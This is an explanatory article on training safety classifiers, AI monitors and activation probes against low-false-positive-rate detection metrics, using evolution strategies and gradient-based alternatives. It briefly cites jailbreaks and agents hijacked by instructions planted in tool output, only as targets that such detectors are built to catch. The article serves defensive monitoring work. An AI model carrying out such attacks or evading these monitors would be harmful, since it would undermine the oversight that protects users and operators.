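# Training classifiers directly on non-differentiable detection metrics with evolution strategies

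## What detection metrics measure and why gradient descent cannot follow them

Developers usually judge a classifier that looks for harmful content, or for misbehaviour by an AI system, by counting how many harmful cases it catches and how many harmless ones it flags by mistake. But they train it by gradient descent, which adjusts the classifier's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) in whichever direction lowers a smooth error function. They use this function in place of the count because a count has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Evolution strategies, a family of optimisation methods that dates back to the 1960s, do not need slopes. They score many slightly altered copies of the weights and move the weights towards the alterations that scored better, so the score can be the detection count itself. The possible gain depends on how much the smooth function differs from the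 count, and the difference can be large when few alarms are allowed.

### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

A filter might check messages to a chatbot for requests for help with building weapons. It gives each message a score, higher for messages that look more harmful, and flags the message when the score passes a threshold. Other detectors work the same way, including monitors, which check an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions, and probes, which are small detectors that read a language model's internal activations.

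At a given threshold, the true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign messages that it flags. A threshold and its two rates make up an operating point. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so neither rate can fall. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

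The area under this curve (AUC, often written AUROC) compresses it to one number. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn harmful message outscores a randomly drawn benign one, with ties counting half:

AUC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

S⁺ is the score of the harmful message and S⁻ is the score of the benign one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But it averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would choose, so it is a poor guide for someone who has to run a detector.

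Operators of real filters work at the far left of the ROC curve, where the FPR is very low. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe filters that Anthropic built against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. They set thresholds so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. If nearly all of that traffic is harmless, as seems likely, these flag rates are close to FPRs. The part of the curve with an FPR below 0.1% can add at most 0.001 to the AUC, so a filter that catches nothing there could still have an AUC of 0.999. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) also criticizes the standard AUC for giving too much weight to high FPRs.

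Rare harm makes a loose operating point more expensive. If a share π of messages is harmful, then the share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for detectors of language-model agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, which looks respectable. But when attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one at the threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. This implies an FPR of about 20%, if recall was near its target. With attacks at 0.1% of cases, the detector's precision would be 0.4%. Only one detector in the comparison had a precision above 50% at the 2% rate.

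### Why a count has no gradient

Suppose that the filter's score is a weighted sum, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is some measured feature of the message. On a test set with P harmful messages and a threshold t,

TPR = (1/P) Σ 1[sᵢ > t],

where the sum runs over the harmful messages and the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a harmful message scores 1.20 against a threshold of 1.50, and its first feature has the value 2. Raising w₁ by 0.001 lifts the score to 1.202, so the filter still misses the message. Unless another message's score was very close to the threshold, every other decision also stays the same, and the TPR does not change. The message crosses the threshold once w₁ has risen by more than 0.15. If the set has ten harmful messages, that crossing raises the TPR by 0.1 at once. The TPR is therefore a step function of the weights, with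 a derivative that is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined.

Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the derivative, so it does not move them where the metric is flat. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, states that stochastic gradient descent "fails entirely" on the plain error count. It adds that minimising that count exactly is NP-hard even for linear rules, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. *Three Things to Know about Deep Metric Learning* (2024) attributes the problem to the step function in the formula for recall. The derivative of a step is a Dirac delta, an infinitely thin spike, which back-propagation, the routine that computes gradients through a neural network, cannot use.

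TPR still changes in steps if we fix the FPR instead of the threshold. To measure TPR at 1% FPR with 100 benign messages, we set the threshold at the second-highest benign score, which leaves one benign message above it. This threshold moves smoothly as the weights change, but which harmful messages lie above it depends only on the order of the scores, and that order changes only when two messages swap places. AUC also changes in steps, but smaller ones. Ten harmful and 100 benign messages make 1,000 pairs, so each swap of a harmful message with a benign one changes the AUC by 0.001. *Constrained Classification and Ranking via Quantiles* (2018) treats TPR and FPR as two cases of one quantity, the share of a chosen subset that the classifier flags, which is piecewise constant and discontinuous for any subset.

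### What cross-entropy supplies instead

The usual remedy is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that training minimises in place of the detection metric. The most common is cross-entropy, also known as log loss. It converts the score s into a probability of harm, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and assigns a loss of −ln p to a harmful message and −ln(1 − p) to a benign one. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score is p − y, where y is 1 for harmful messages and 0 for benign ones. For a harmful message, the derivative is −0.7 at p = 0.3 and still −0.01 at p = 0.99. Every message therefore contributes to the gradient at every step, whether or not any decision is about to change.

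Some theory supports the substitution. A surrogate such as cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is a differentiable upper bound on the error count, as *Improving SAM Requires Rethinking its Optimization Formulation* (2024) explains, so a low enough loss guarantees few errors. The guarantee is weak when the loss settles well above zero. It also covers both kinds of error together, at one fixed threshold. Cross-entropy does not account for an alarm budget, so a benign message in the middle of the ranking contributes to the gradient even if no operator would set the threshold that low. *Don't stop me now* (2026) discusses this gap as loss-metric mismatch, including its effect on the choice of which saved version of the weights to keep, which developers may overlook. The version with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data may not score best on the metric.

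### Detectors C and D

The gap can be large. In one example, a test set has 100 benign messages and ten harmful ones. Detector C ranks five harmful messages above everything else and the other five just after the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th benign messages. Detector D ranks ten benign messages first, then all ten harmful ones, then the remaining 90 benign ones.

AUC is the fraction of harmful-benign pairs in which the harmful message scores higher. In C, the top five harmful messages each score above all 100 benign ones, and the other five score above 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. That is 750 of 1,000 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. In D, each harmful message scores above 90 benign ones, so the AUC is 0.90.

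Log loss depends on a detector's probabilities as well as its ranking, and a detector that ranks well can have badly scaled probabilities. A fair comparison should therefore give each detector the best probabilities its ranking allows, which the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm finds. Wherever a group of messages has a higher rate of harm than the group ranked above it, the algorithm merges the two and assigns both the joint rate. *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* (Brümmer and du Preez, 2013) builds on a result from 1955 to show that this gives the unique minimum of the log loss among all assignments that keep the ranking. In D, the ten benign messages at the top merge with the ten harmful ones below them into a group of 20 with probability 0.5, and the bottom 90 get probability 0. The total loss is 20 × ln 2, about 13.9, or 0.13 per message. In C, the top five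 add no loss. The five buried harmful messages get probabilities of 1/11 or 1/21 and contribute three quarters of the total loss, which is about 19.4, or 0.18 per message.

| | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Log loss per message, best recalibration | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 50% | 0% |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 60% | 100% |

At 1% FPR the operator can afford one false alarm. C catches half of the harmful messages and D catches none, although D is ahead on both AUC and log loss. At 10% FPR D is far better. So neither is the better detector until somebody names a budget, and cross-entropy has nowhere to put one. (Its verdict is not fixed for all time: counting each benign message ten times in the loss reverses it, with a total of about 31 for C and 34 for D. Modified losses deserve a try before anyone gives up on gradients.)

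The example is contrived, but Gao (2026) reports a similar result for real monitors in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. A probe on an agent built from the language model Qwen2.5-7B predicted whether the agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold Gao had fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The ranking may not be the only cause. The AUROC refers to single attempts, while the alarm rates refer to cases of up to ten attempts each. The threshold was also stricter than intended, since the probe raised no false alarms on the test data at the 5% budget or even at the 10% budget.

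A smaller experiment by Gao shows the C-and-D pattern in real data. In an exploratory run, Gao trained a probe that predicts whether a Llama model will refuse a request. The training target was partial AUC, the area under the curve over a limited range of FPR, here 0 to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while TPR at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1% with fewer false alarms than before. This is thin evidence for a training recipe because Gao had already inspected the test results, and a separate version aimed at the 5% budget cut TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%.

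### Methods that need only the value

A gradient-free method needs only the metric's value for each candidate. The simplest such method adds a small random change to each of the current weights, measures TPR at 1% FPR for the altered copy, keeps whichever version did better, and repeats. It uses no derivatives, so jumps in the metric do no harm as long as the random changes are big enough to carry some message across the threshold. Between C and D at 1% FPR, it would keep C. Evolution strategies use the measurements more efficiently by combining the results of many altered copies into one update, but they also need only the metric's value. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) states that they query f(x) and never ∇f, and that they work for discontinuous functions.

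Researchers have already tuned language models on non-differentiable objectives. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) introduced MeZO, which tunes a model by running it with slightly altered weights and comparing the results. Its experiments suggest that MeZO can optimise objectives that back-propagation usually cannot. *FZOO* (2025) describes a faster related method that used F1, a score combining precision and recall, as its training objective on the question-answering task SQuAD, and improved on MeZO by 5.53% on average. These results support the mechanism, but question answering differs from detection, so they don't show whether it produces better detectors.

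### Weights and thresholds

Choosing a threshold does not require such methods. Once the weights are fixed, the threshold is a single number, and neither rate can increase as it rises, so we can sort the scores and pick the threshold that gives the desired rate. *Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization of Non-decomposable Objectives* (2021) states more generally that if no two examples share an output, tuning thresholds alone can satisfy any feasible limit on a rate such as the FPR.

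Developers already choose thresholds directly on the metric. For the earlier generation of Anthropic's filters, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a sweep over pairs of thresholds, one for the input classifier and one for the output classifier. The developers kept the pair with the highest TPR on jailbreaks among those within set FPR limits, one of which allowed a rise of at most 0.5% on multi-turn WildChat conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) picks the threshold that minimises a weighted error on validation data. The weights are 50 for one class of false alarms, which the paper calls overtriggering, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on benign inputs chosen to be hard.

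Adjusting the threshold selects a different point on the ROC curve that the weights produce, but it does not change the curve. D's true positive rate stays at zero until the FPR reaches 10%, so no threshold lets D detect any positives within a 1% FPR budget.

Fitting scores with a surrogate loss and then tuning the threshold on the real metric is still sound under some conditions. Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2015) proved in *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* that, for a family of metrics that includes the F-measure, the resulting detector's shortfall from the best achievable value has an upper bound that depends on its shortfall in surrogate loss. TPR under a cap on FPR is outside that family, but by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking messages by their true probability of harm gives the highest possible TPR at every FPR. With that ranking, nobody would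 have to choose between C and D. A small probe trained on a few hundred harmful examples will make some ranking errors, and cross-entropy doesn't account for the FPR cap in determining where they fall. Searching for weights that score well on the metric itself may therefore do better.

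## Writing down the metric and the data it needs

To search for weights that do well on a detection metric, developers need a program that takes a detector's scores on a labelled data set and returns one number, the fitness. The search raises the fitness through any weight changes that work, including ones that exploit flaws in the formula or chance patterns in the sample.

### Four objectives

Suppose the data set has m harmful messages with scores sᵢ and n benign ones, and write b₍ⱼ₎ for the j-th highest benign score. An FPR budget of β allows k false alarms, where k is βn rounded down, so the threshold goes at the next benign score:

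TPR at FPR β = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[sᵢ > b₍ₖ₊₁₎]

This objective depends only on how many harmful messages score higher than one particular benign message. A harmful message that scores just below that benign message counts the same as one ranked last.

Partial AUC averages the TPR over a range of FPRs, from α to β. Narasimhan and Agarwal (2016), in *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve*, give a version for finite samples:

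pAUC(α, β) = 1/(m(q − p)) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[sᵢ > b₍ⱼ₎], with j running from p + 1 to q

Here p is αn rounded down and q is βn rounded up. The formula gives the share of harmful-benign pairs in the right order, counting only the benign messages ranked from p + 1 to q.

A third objective computes the same area on a logarithmic FPR axis:

logAUC(α, β) = 1/ln(β/α) ∫ TPR(u) du/u, with u running from α to β

Every tenfold range of FPR now gets the same weight. Over the range from 0.1% to 10%, FPRs below 1% make up half of the logarithmic area but only one eleventh of the plain area. The lower limit must be above zero because zero has no logarithm. Values also look low to anyone used to AUC. Random guessing gets about 0.0215 over this range, according to *Advancements in Ligand-Based Virtual Screening*, a paper on ranking candidate drug molecules.

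The fourth objective is a weighted average of error rates, E = Σ w_g e_g / Σ w_g, where e_g is the FPR on a benign data set g or the miss rate (1 − TPR) on a harmful one. It suits developers who care about several kinds of input. The test metric in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* combines nine such rates, with separate entries for long inputs, multi-turn conversations and known jailbreaks. The average can be low even when the classifier fails completely on one data set, if it does well on the others. Taking the maximum of the weighted rates prevents this, but then only improvements on the worst data set lower the objective.

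Detectors C and D from the earlier example show how much these objectives can differ. C ranks half of the harmful messages above everything else and scatters the other half among the benign ones. D ranks ten of the 100 benign messages first, followed by all the harmful ones.

| Objective | Detector C | Detector D | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR at 10% FPR | 60% | 100% | D |
| Partial AUC, FPR 0–10% | 0.50 | 0.00 | C |
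| Partial AUC, FPR 5–20% | 0.57 | 0.67 | D |
| Log-axis AUC, FPR 5–20% | 0.55 | 0.50 | C |
| Weighted error, FPR and misses 10:1 (lower is better) | 0.045 | 0.091 | C |
| Weighted error, FPR and misses 1:1 (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.05 | D |

An operator with a firm 10% FPR budget wants D, which catches everything at that point. Partial AUC from 0 to 10% gives D no credit, because it averages over tighter budgets that this operator will never use. Averaging over a range on both sides of the budget puts D ahead again, but the logarithmic axis gives the tighter budgets enough extra weight to reverse the order. The weighted sum uses an exchange rate between FPR and recall instead of a budget, and it favours C whenever one point of FPR counts for more than five points of recall.

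The weighted sum sets no limit on the FPR, so the weights determine it. The Gemini developers first tried a weight on misses one fifth as large as their final one. For the probe they eventually selected, raising the weight to its final value increased the FPR on ordinary short prompts from 0.21% to 0.7%, but reduced the share of attacks from automated red teaming that the probe missed from 70% to 42%.

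### Review budgets and base rates

A team may be able to read only a limited number of flagged messages a day. *Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization of Non-decomposable Objectives* includes an objective for this case, precision at k, which is the share of flags that are correct when the detector flags exactly k messages. With k fixed, maximising precision also maximises recall, since both are proportional to the number of harmful messages caught.

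Precision at k is hard to use on a typical test set, however, because harmful messages make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. If half the set is harmful, every reasonable detector's top k messages may all be harmful. Converting the flag budget into an FPR is easier. When harm is rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so a team that can read 1,000 flags per million messages can tolerate an FPR of about 0.1%. The objective that fits this budget is TPR at that FPR.

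A detector can score well on this objective even though most of its flags are wrong. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful and a detector has a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 0.1%. A million messages contain 100 harmful ones, of which the detector catches 90. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign ones. Only about 8% of its flags are right, so reviewers read about 11 false alarms for every real case. Catching all 100 harmful messages would raise precision only to 9%, while halving the FPR would raise it to 15%. For half of the flags to be right, the FPR would have to fall to 0.009%. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) raises the same problem in membership inference research, where researchers report TPR at FPRs of 1% or less but overlook how rare true cases are.

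If the filter blocks messages instead of sending them to reviewers, each false alarm means refusing a user's harmless message. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the company's first generation of filters raised refusals on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million. At a rate of 0.05%, the later system that Cunningham and colleagues describe would refuse about 500 per million.

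Base rates also give a way to choose the weights in a weighted sum. If a share π of messages is harmful, a false alarm costs c_F and a miss costs c_M, the expected cost per message is

(1 − π)·c_F·FPR + π·c_M·(1 − TPR).

The weights should therefore be (1 − π)c_F and πc_M. The Gemini developers weight ordinary prompts against attacks at ten to one. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, that ratio implies that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Developers who find that figure too high or too low should change the weights.

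### Low-FPR metrics against AUC

Privacy researchers have argued in detail for judging detectors only at low FPRs. Their detectors are membership inference attacks, which guess whether a given record was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected that average accuracy does not show whether an attack can identify any training record with confidence. They proposed reporting TPR at FPRs of 0.1% or less, and most earlier attacks performed poorly by that standard. In *ImpMIA* (2025), two attacks on models trained on the CIFAR-10 image data set both have an AUC of about 0.81, but at a very low FPR one catches 2.76% of the training records and the other far fewer.

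Results for monitors of language models follow the same pattern. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, a new training objective raised a probe's AUROC by only 0.8 points, from 97.4% to 98.2%, but raised its TPR at 1% FPR by 35.55% relative to the baseline.

*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* calls complaints of this kind against AUC "misinformed". It argues that AUC has less sampling noise because it uses all the data, and that, averaged over many test systems, AUC predicts performance at the top of the ranking better than measures designed for that purpose. But it grants that a single AUC value may mislead. This matters more in training than the average result does, because an evolution-strategies run compares altered copies of one detector, usually on one data set. If the copy with the highest AUC has D's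 kind of curve, the run will move towards it.

Noise is a more serious concern. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found ordinary AUROC unreliable at low FPRs and TPR at a single FPR too noisy, so they used the area under the ROC curve between 0.1% and 10% FPR, with FPR on a log axis. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports partial AUC alongside TPR at a low FPR for similar reasons. A reasonable compromise is to use a partial or log-axis area near the FPR budget as the fitness, and to check the final detector's TPR at the budget.

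### How many messages the metric needs

The amount of noise depends mostly on the number of false alarms. At a fixed threshold, the standard deviation of this number across samples is about the square root of its expected value, as long as false alarms are rare. With 10,000 benign messages and an FPR of 0.1%, we expect ten false alarms, give or take 3.2, so the measured FPR has a relative error of about 32%. Reducing the error to 10% requires 100 expected false alarms, or 100,000 benign messages.

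The TPR takes less data to estimate because it is not close to zero. With 1,000 harmful messages and a TPR of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points.

When the threshold comes from the benign sample, error in the FPR also causes error in the TPR. The eleventh-highest of 10,000 benign scores is the threshold for a 0.1% budget, but the true FPR above it typically lies between 0.08% and 0.14%. Suppose the detector's TPR rises by 20 points for each tenfold rise in FPR. A 30% error in the FPR then shifts the TPR by about 2.6 points, twice the error from the harmful sample. Collecting more benign messages, which are usually cheaper, would therefore reduce the error for this detector much more than collecting more harmful ones.

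For a weighted sum at a fixed threshold, the variances of the separate rates add up:

Var(E) = Σ (w_g / Σw)² · e_g(1 − e_g) / n_g

where n_g is the size of data set g. The Gemini validation data include 8,283 short benign prompts, enough for about eight false alarms at an FPR of 0.1%, but only 80 multi-turn attacks. At a TPR of 80%, those 80 attacks give a standard error of 4.5 points. A difference of three points between two probes on that data set alone would mean little.

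An area over a range of FPRs still needs benign data at the low end of the range. One of the benign test sets in the segment-coherence paper has 50 items, so the smallest nonzero FPR it can measure is 2%. The log-axis area starts at 0.1%, and the stretch from 0.1% to 2% makes up 65% of the axis. About two thirds of the reported area therefore depends on the one or two highest-scoring benign items. A search that used this area as its fitness could gain a lot by lowering those items' scores without improving the detector, which is a form of selection noise.

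### Why small batches distort the metric

Cross-entropy is an average over messages, so a random batch of 100 messages gives a noisy estimate of it, and the noise cancels over many batches. This doesn't hold for TPR at a fixed FPR, because whether a harmful message counts as caught depends on the benign messages that set the threshold. Partial AUC has the same difficulty because the benign messages included in its sum can change with the scoring function, as Narasimhan and Agarwal point out.

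Suppose a data set has 200 benign messages and the false-alarm budget is 1%, which allows two false alarms. Two benign messages score 9 and 8, the other 198 score 3 or less, and every harmful message scores 5. On the whole set, the threshold is the third-highest benign score, which is at most 3, so the detector catches every harmful message. If the set is split into two batches of 100 benign messages each, with both high scorers in the first, each batch allows one false alarm. The threshold is then 8 in the first batch, giving a TPR of zero, and at most 3 in the second, giving a TPR of 100%. The average over the batches is 50%, although the TPR on the whole set is 100%.

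The distortion is worse at tighter budgets. At an FPR of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 benign messages produces one false alarm on average. Even with the correct threshold, about 37% of such samples contain no false alarms, 37% contain one, and 26% contain two or more. If each batch sets its own threshold at its second-highest benign score, the true FPR averages 0.2%, twice the budget. A batch with 100 benign messages allows no false alarms, so the threshold goes at the highest benign score and the true FPR averages about 1%. Training on such batches with a metric called "TPR at 0.1% FPR" would actually optimise TPR at a budget around ten times looser.

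The implicit-threshold method in *Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization* reduces the problem by pooling batches. In experiments on face images, it resets the threshold after every 1,000 updates, using ten pooled batches of 512 images. Gradient-free methods need no gradient from each batch, so they can score the whole data set in pieces, keep the scores, and compute the metric once at the end.

### Choices inside the fitness function

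The formulas above refit the threshold for each altered copy of the detector. Adding a constant to every score then changes nothing, so the search cannot gain by simply flagging more. If developers instead hold the threshold fixed and use TPR alone as the fitness, the search can reach 100% by raising every score until the detector flags everything. A fixed threshold therefore needs a penalty, for example

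fitness = TPR − λ·max(0, FPR − β),

and a choice of λ. A hard cut-off, which gives the worst possible fitness to any copy that exceeds the budget, avoids λ but makes the objective jump. The Gemini developers sometimes measured a metric with hard FPR limits and found it "too confusing due to discontinuities". The fixed threshold has one real advantage: TPR and FPR become plain averages over messages, so small batches estimate both without bias (though not the penalty, which is not linear in the FPR).

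Refitting is safer for most small detectors. The deployment threshold should still come from fresh benign messages, because the search tends to lower the scores of the benign messages that set the threshold during training. Thresholds can also fail to carry over for other reasons, as with Gao's probe.

Plateaus are the next difficulty. Altered copies with the same TPR tie, and evolution strategies learn nothing from comparing them. A small extra term can break the ties:

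fitness = TPR at FPR β + ε·g, with g between 0 and 1 and ε below 1/m

One more caught message adds 1/m, so the extra term can never outweigh it. For g, developers can use partial AUC, which moves in finer steps, or the average over harmful messages of 1/(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − t)/τ)), where t is the threshold and τ sets the smoothness. This average rises as a missed message's score approaches the threshold, but it also depends on the scale of the scores. When the detector misses most harmful messages, the search could raise the average just by shrinking all the scores, so developers should first divide the scores by their spread on benign messages.

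The metric also depends on how the code handles tied scores. If a detector gives every message the same score, its TPR at that threshold is 0% when the code flags only scores above the threshold, but 100% when it also flags scores equal to it. In the second case the FPR is also 100%, which will go unnoticed if the code assumes that the FPR is within budget. Rounding probabilities to 1.0 can create such ties, so it is better to rank messages by their raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities.

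Many detectors score every token (a word or part of a word), and the fitness function has to turn these scores into one per conversation. Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long text. In the Gemini results, a linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99% of long-context attacks. For one of their low-compute probes, Cunningham and colleagues smooth the token scores with a moving average and take the highest value. In the Gemini results, this rule cut the miss rate to 1.7% but raised the FPR on long benign inputs from 0.5% to 13.6%.

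The maximum token score is more likely to exceed the threshold in a longer text. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a conversation of 3,000 tokens would have a chance of about 0.3%, three times a 0.1% budget. Real token scores are correlated, so the exact figure will differ. Developers should measure FPR per conversation, on benign conversations as long as those in real use. A single technical term can also set off a false alarm under the maximum. Instead of taking the maximum, the segment-coherence probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens. On chemical-weapons tests with a Llama model, this raised the log-axis area from 78.9% to 81.0%, a modest gain given that the standard deviation across runs was between one and three points.

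Some messages will have no score, perhaps because a language-model classifier returned an answer that the program could not read. Dropping them lets the search improve its fitness by failing on difficult messages. Suppose a copy fails on 100 of 1,000 harmful messages and catches 720 of the other 900. Its TPR is 80% if the program drops the failures and 72% if it counts them as misses. A cautious rule is to give a failed harmful message the lowest possible score and a failed benign message the highest. *A Thoroughly Validated Virtual Screening Strategy for Discovery of Novel HDAC3 Inhibitors*, a drug-discovery paper, likewise keeps molecules that its software could not process in the ranking, with a maximum or minimum score. But if the deployed filter will block every message that it cannot score, a failure counts as a flag, so both kinds of message should get the highest score. An altered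 copy that crashes also needs a finite fitness, such as a TPR of zero, because a single undefined value can corrupt the whole update.

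## Gradient-based alternatives to try first

Searching directly on the metric requires scoring many altered detectors on a large benign data set, and some of the improvement it finds will be due to chance. Gradient training takes less compute, and developers can bring it closer to the metric in several ways. It makes sense to try these in order of effort. The easiest is to adjust how the detector turns its scores into flags. The next is to reweight the training data, then to replace cross-entropy with a smooth version of the metric, and finally to learn a loss from measured metric values.

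### Changes that keep the trained weights

Moving the threshold takes almost no effort, but it only selects a point on a fixed ROC curve. Using separate thresholds for different kinds of input can change the curve. Suppose benign long conversations tend to score higher than benign short ones, so that under a single threshold most false alarms come from long conversations. Raising the threshold for long conversations and lowering it for short ones can catch more harmful conversations at the same overall FPR. At the best pair of thresholds, allowing one more false alarm would catch the same number of additional harmful conversations in either group.

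Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Iterative Example Weighting*, work out such adjustments from metric values. In the simplest version, they divide the data into L clusters and give each class in each cluster an unknown weight, which makes 2L unknowns for a detector with two classes. They then build 2L test classifiers, each of which mixes the existing classifier with a rule that always predicts one class inside one cluster. Measuring the metric for each test classifier gives 2L linear equations, and solving them gives the weights. The final rule flags a message when

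ln(p / (1 − p)) > ln(W_benign / W_harmful),

where p is the detector's probability of harm and the two weights are those of the message's cluster. This amounts to one threshold per cluster. If the metric is not a linear function of the class rates, the method repeats the procedure around each new classifier. In experiments with mislabelled images and with test data unlike the training data, it matched or beat the best existing methods.

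The order of messages within each cluster stays the same, however, so a detector that ranks messages badly within a cluster will still rank them badly. Small clusters also make the thresholds noisy. With 10,000 benign messages, an FPR budget of 0.1% allows ten false alarms, or two per cluster if there are five clusters.

If a detector scores every token, the rule for combining those scores can also be changed without retraining. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes on activations averaged over each prompt. When they also averaged at test time, the probe did worse than the smallest language-model classifier in their comparison, which used about 0.6% as much compute as the guarded model. When they changed only the scoring rule, taking the highest smoothed token score instead, the probe performed between classifiers using 2% and 9% as much compute as the guarded model.

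### Reweighting the training data

Multiplying the loss on every benign message by a constant c makes false alarms more expensive in training. Take a group of similar messages of which a share q is harmful. Weighted cross-entropy is lowest for this group at

p = q / (q + c(1 − q)),

which is the same as a score of ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln c. Every group's score falls by the same amount, ln c, and the ranking does not change. A detector flexible enough to fit the true probability in every group therefore gains nothing from class weights.

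A linear probe usually can't fit every group, and class weights affect which groups it gets wrong. The predicted probability reaches one half where harmful and benign messages are equally common if c = 1, but where harmful messages outnumber benign ones by 100 to one if c = 100. Messages in that second region are near the top of the ranking, where a strict threshold also lies, so the larger weight gives the fit there more influence on the loss. Even a weight of ten reversed which of detectors C and D had the lower log loss.

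Developers can train with five or six values of c and keep the detector with the best validation TPR at the budget. This takes little compute for a probe and is often feasible for a larger classifier. But c applies equally to all benign messages, although only the highest-scoring ones affect TPR at a 0.1% FPR. A more precise method is to give extra weight to the benign messages that the current detector scores highest. After retraining, other benign messages may take their place, so this method needs several rounds.

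### Smooth versions of TPR and partial AUC

A smooth surrogate can include the budget in the loss. For TPR at a fixed FPR, it replaces the step at the threshold with an S-shaped curve:

smooth TPR = (1/m) Σᵢ σ((sᵢ − t)/τ), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

As before, m is the number of harmful messages, sᵢ are their scores, and the threshold t is the score of the benign message just outside the budget. The temperature τ sets the width of the curve. For a linear detector, the gradient is

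(1/(mτ)) Σᵢ σ′((sᵢ − t)/τ) · (xᵢ − x_t),

where xᵢ holds the features of harmful message i and x_t holds those of the benign message at the threshold. Each step moves the weights towards the harmful messages near the threshold and away from one benign message. Relying on one benign message makes the updates erratic. Averaging over several benign messages of similar rank steadies them, but makes the budget less exact.

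The temperature is hard to set. The harmful message from the first example scored 1.20 against a threshold of 1.50. At τ = 1, its slope (the derivative of its term with respect to its score) is 0.24, and a second message three points below the threshold still has a slope of 0.05, so training also raises the scores of messages that may never cross the threshold. At τ = 0.1, the first message has a slope of 0.45 and the second has almost no slope, which is closer to the metric. But at τ = 0.02, even the first message has a slope of only 0.00002, and training stalls. A common remedy is to start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

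For partial AUC from zero up to the budget, the usual surrogate compares each harmful message with the k highest-scoring benign ones:

L = (1/(mk)) Σᵢ Σⱼ ln(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − b₍ⱼ₎))), with j running from 1 to k

Benign messages below rank k do not contribute to the loss. Narasimhan and Agarwal's support-vector method minimises a different bound on the same kind of quantity.

This loss never goes flat for misordered pairs, so training does not stall, but it also gives weight to pairs that training is unlikely to correct. A harmful message that scores 10 points below a benign one adds 10 to the sum, while one that scores 0.1 below adds 0.74, although the metric counts each as one misordered pair. The gradient on the first message is about twice as large as the gradient on the second, which a small change could put in the right order.

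A small k also causes overfitting. With 10,000 benign messages and a budget of 0.1%, k is 10, and a probe with thousands of weights can lower the scores of those ten messages without learning anything that applies to others. Extending the range to an FPR of 1% brings in 100 benign messages, but the objective then matches the 0.1% budget less closely. Overfitting may be why Gao's partial-AUC training helped at the 10% budget and hurt at the 5% one, though two runs can't rule out chance. Small batches distort both surrogates as well as the metric, so developers should rank messages over a large pool of recent scores.

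### Learning a loss from metric values

From 2019 to 2021, researchers at Google and Apple developed methods that adapt the loss to measured values of the metric. These methods also work when the metric has no known formula.

In *Metric-Optimized Example Weights*, Zhao, Milani Fard and colleagues (2019) learn how much each training example should count. They compress each example and its label into a few numbers, z, and make the example's weight proportional to σ(z·α), where α is a short list of coefficients. A typical run starts by training a model for each of 20 random choices of α and measuring the metric for each model on validation data. The method then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values along with their uncertainty, to these results and uses it to pick 20 promising new choices of α. After ten rounds, it keeps the best of the 200 models. The method trains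 each model by gradient descent but searches over α without gradients.

In a simulation that aimed to maximize precision at 95% recall, equal weights gave 20.8% precision, learned weights gave 23.2%, and the best possible value was 25%. Part of this gain came from correcting for a difference between the training and test distributions. Importance weighting, the standard correction for such a difference, reached 21.8% without using the metric, a gain of 1 point compared with 2.4 for the learned weights.

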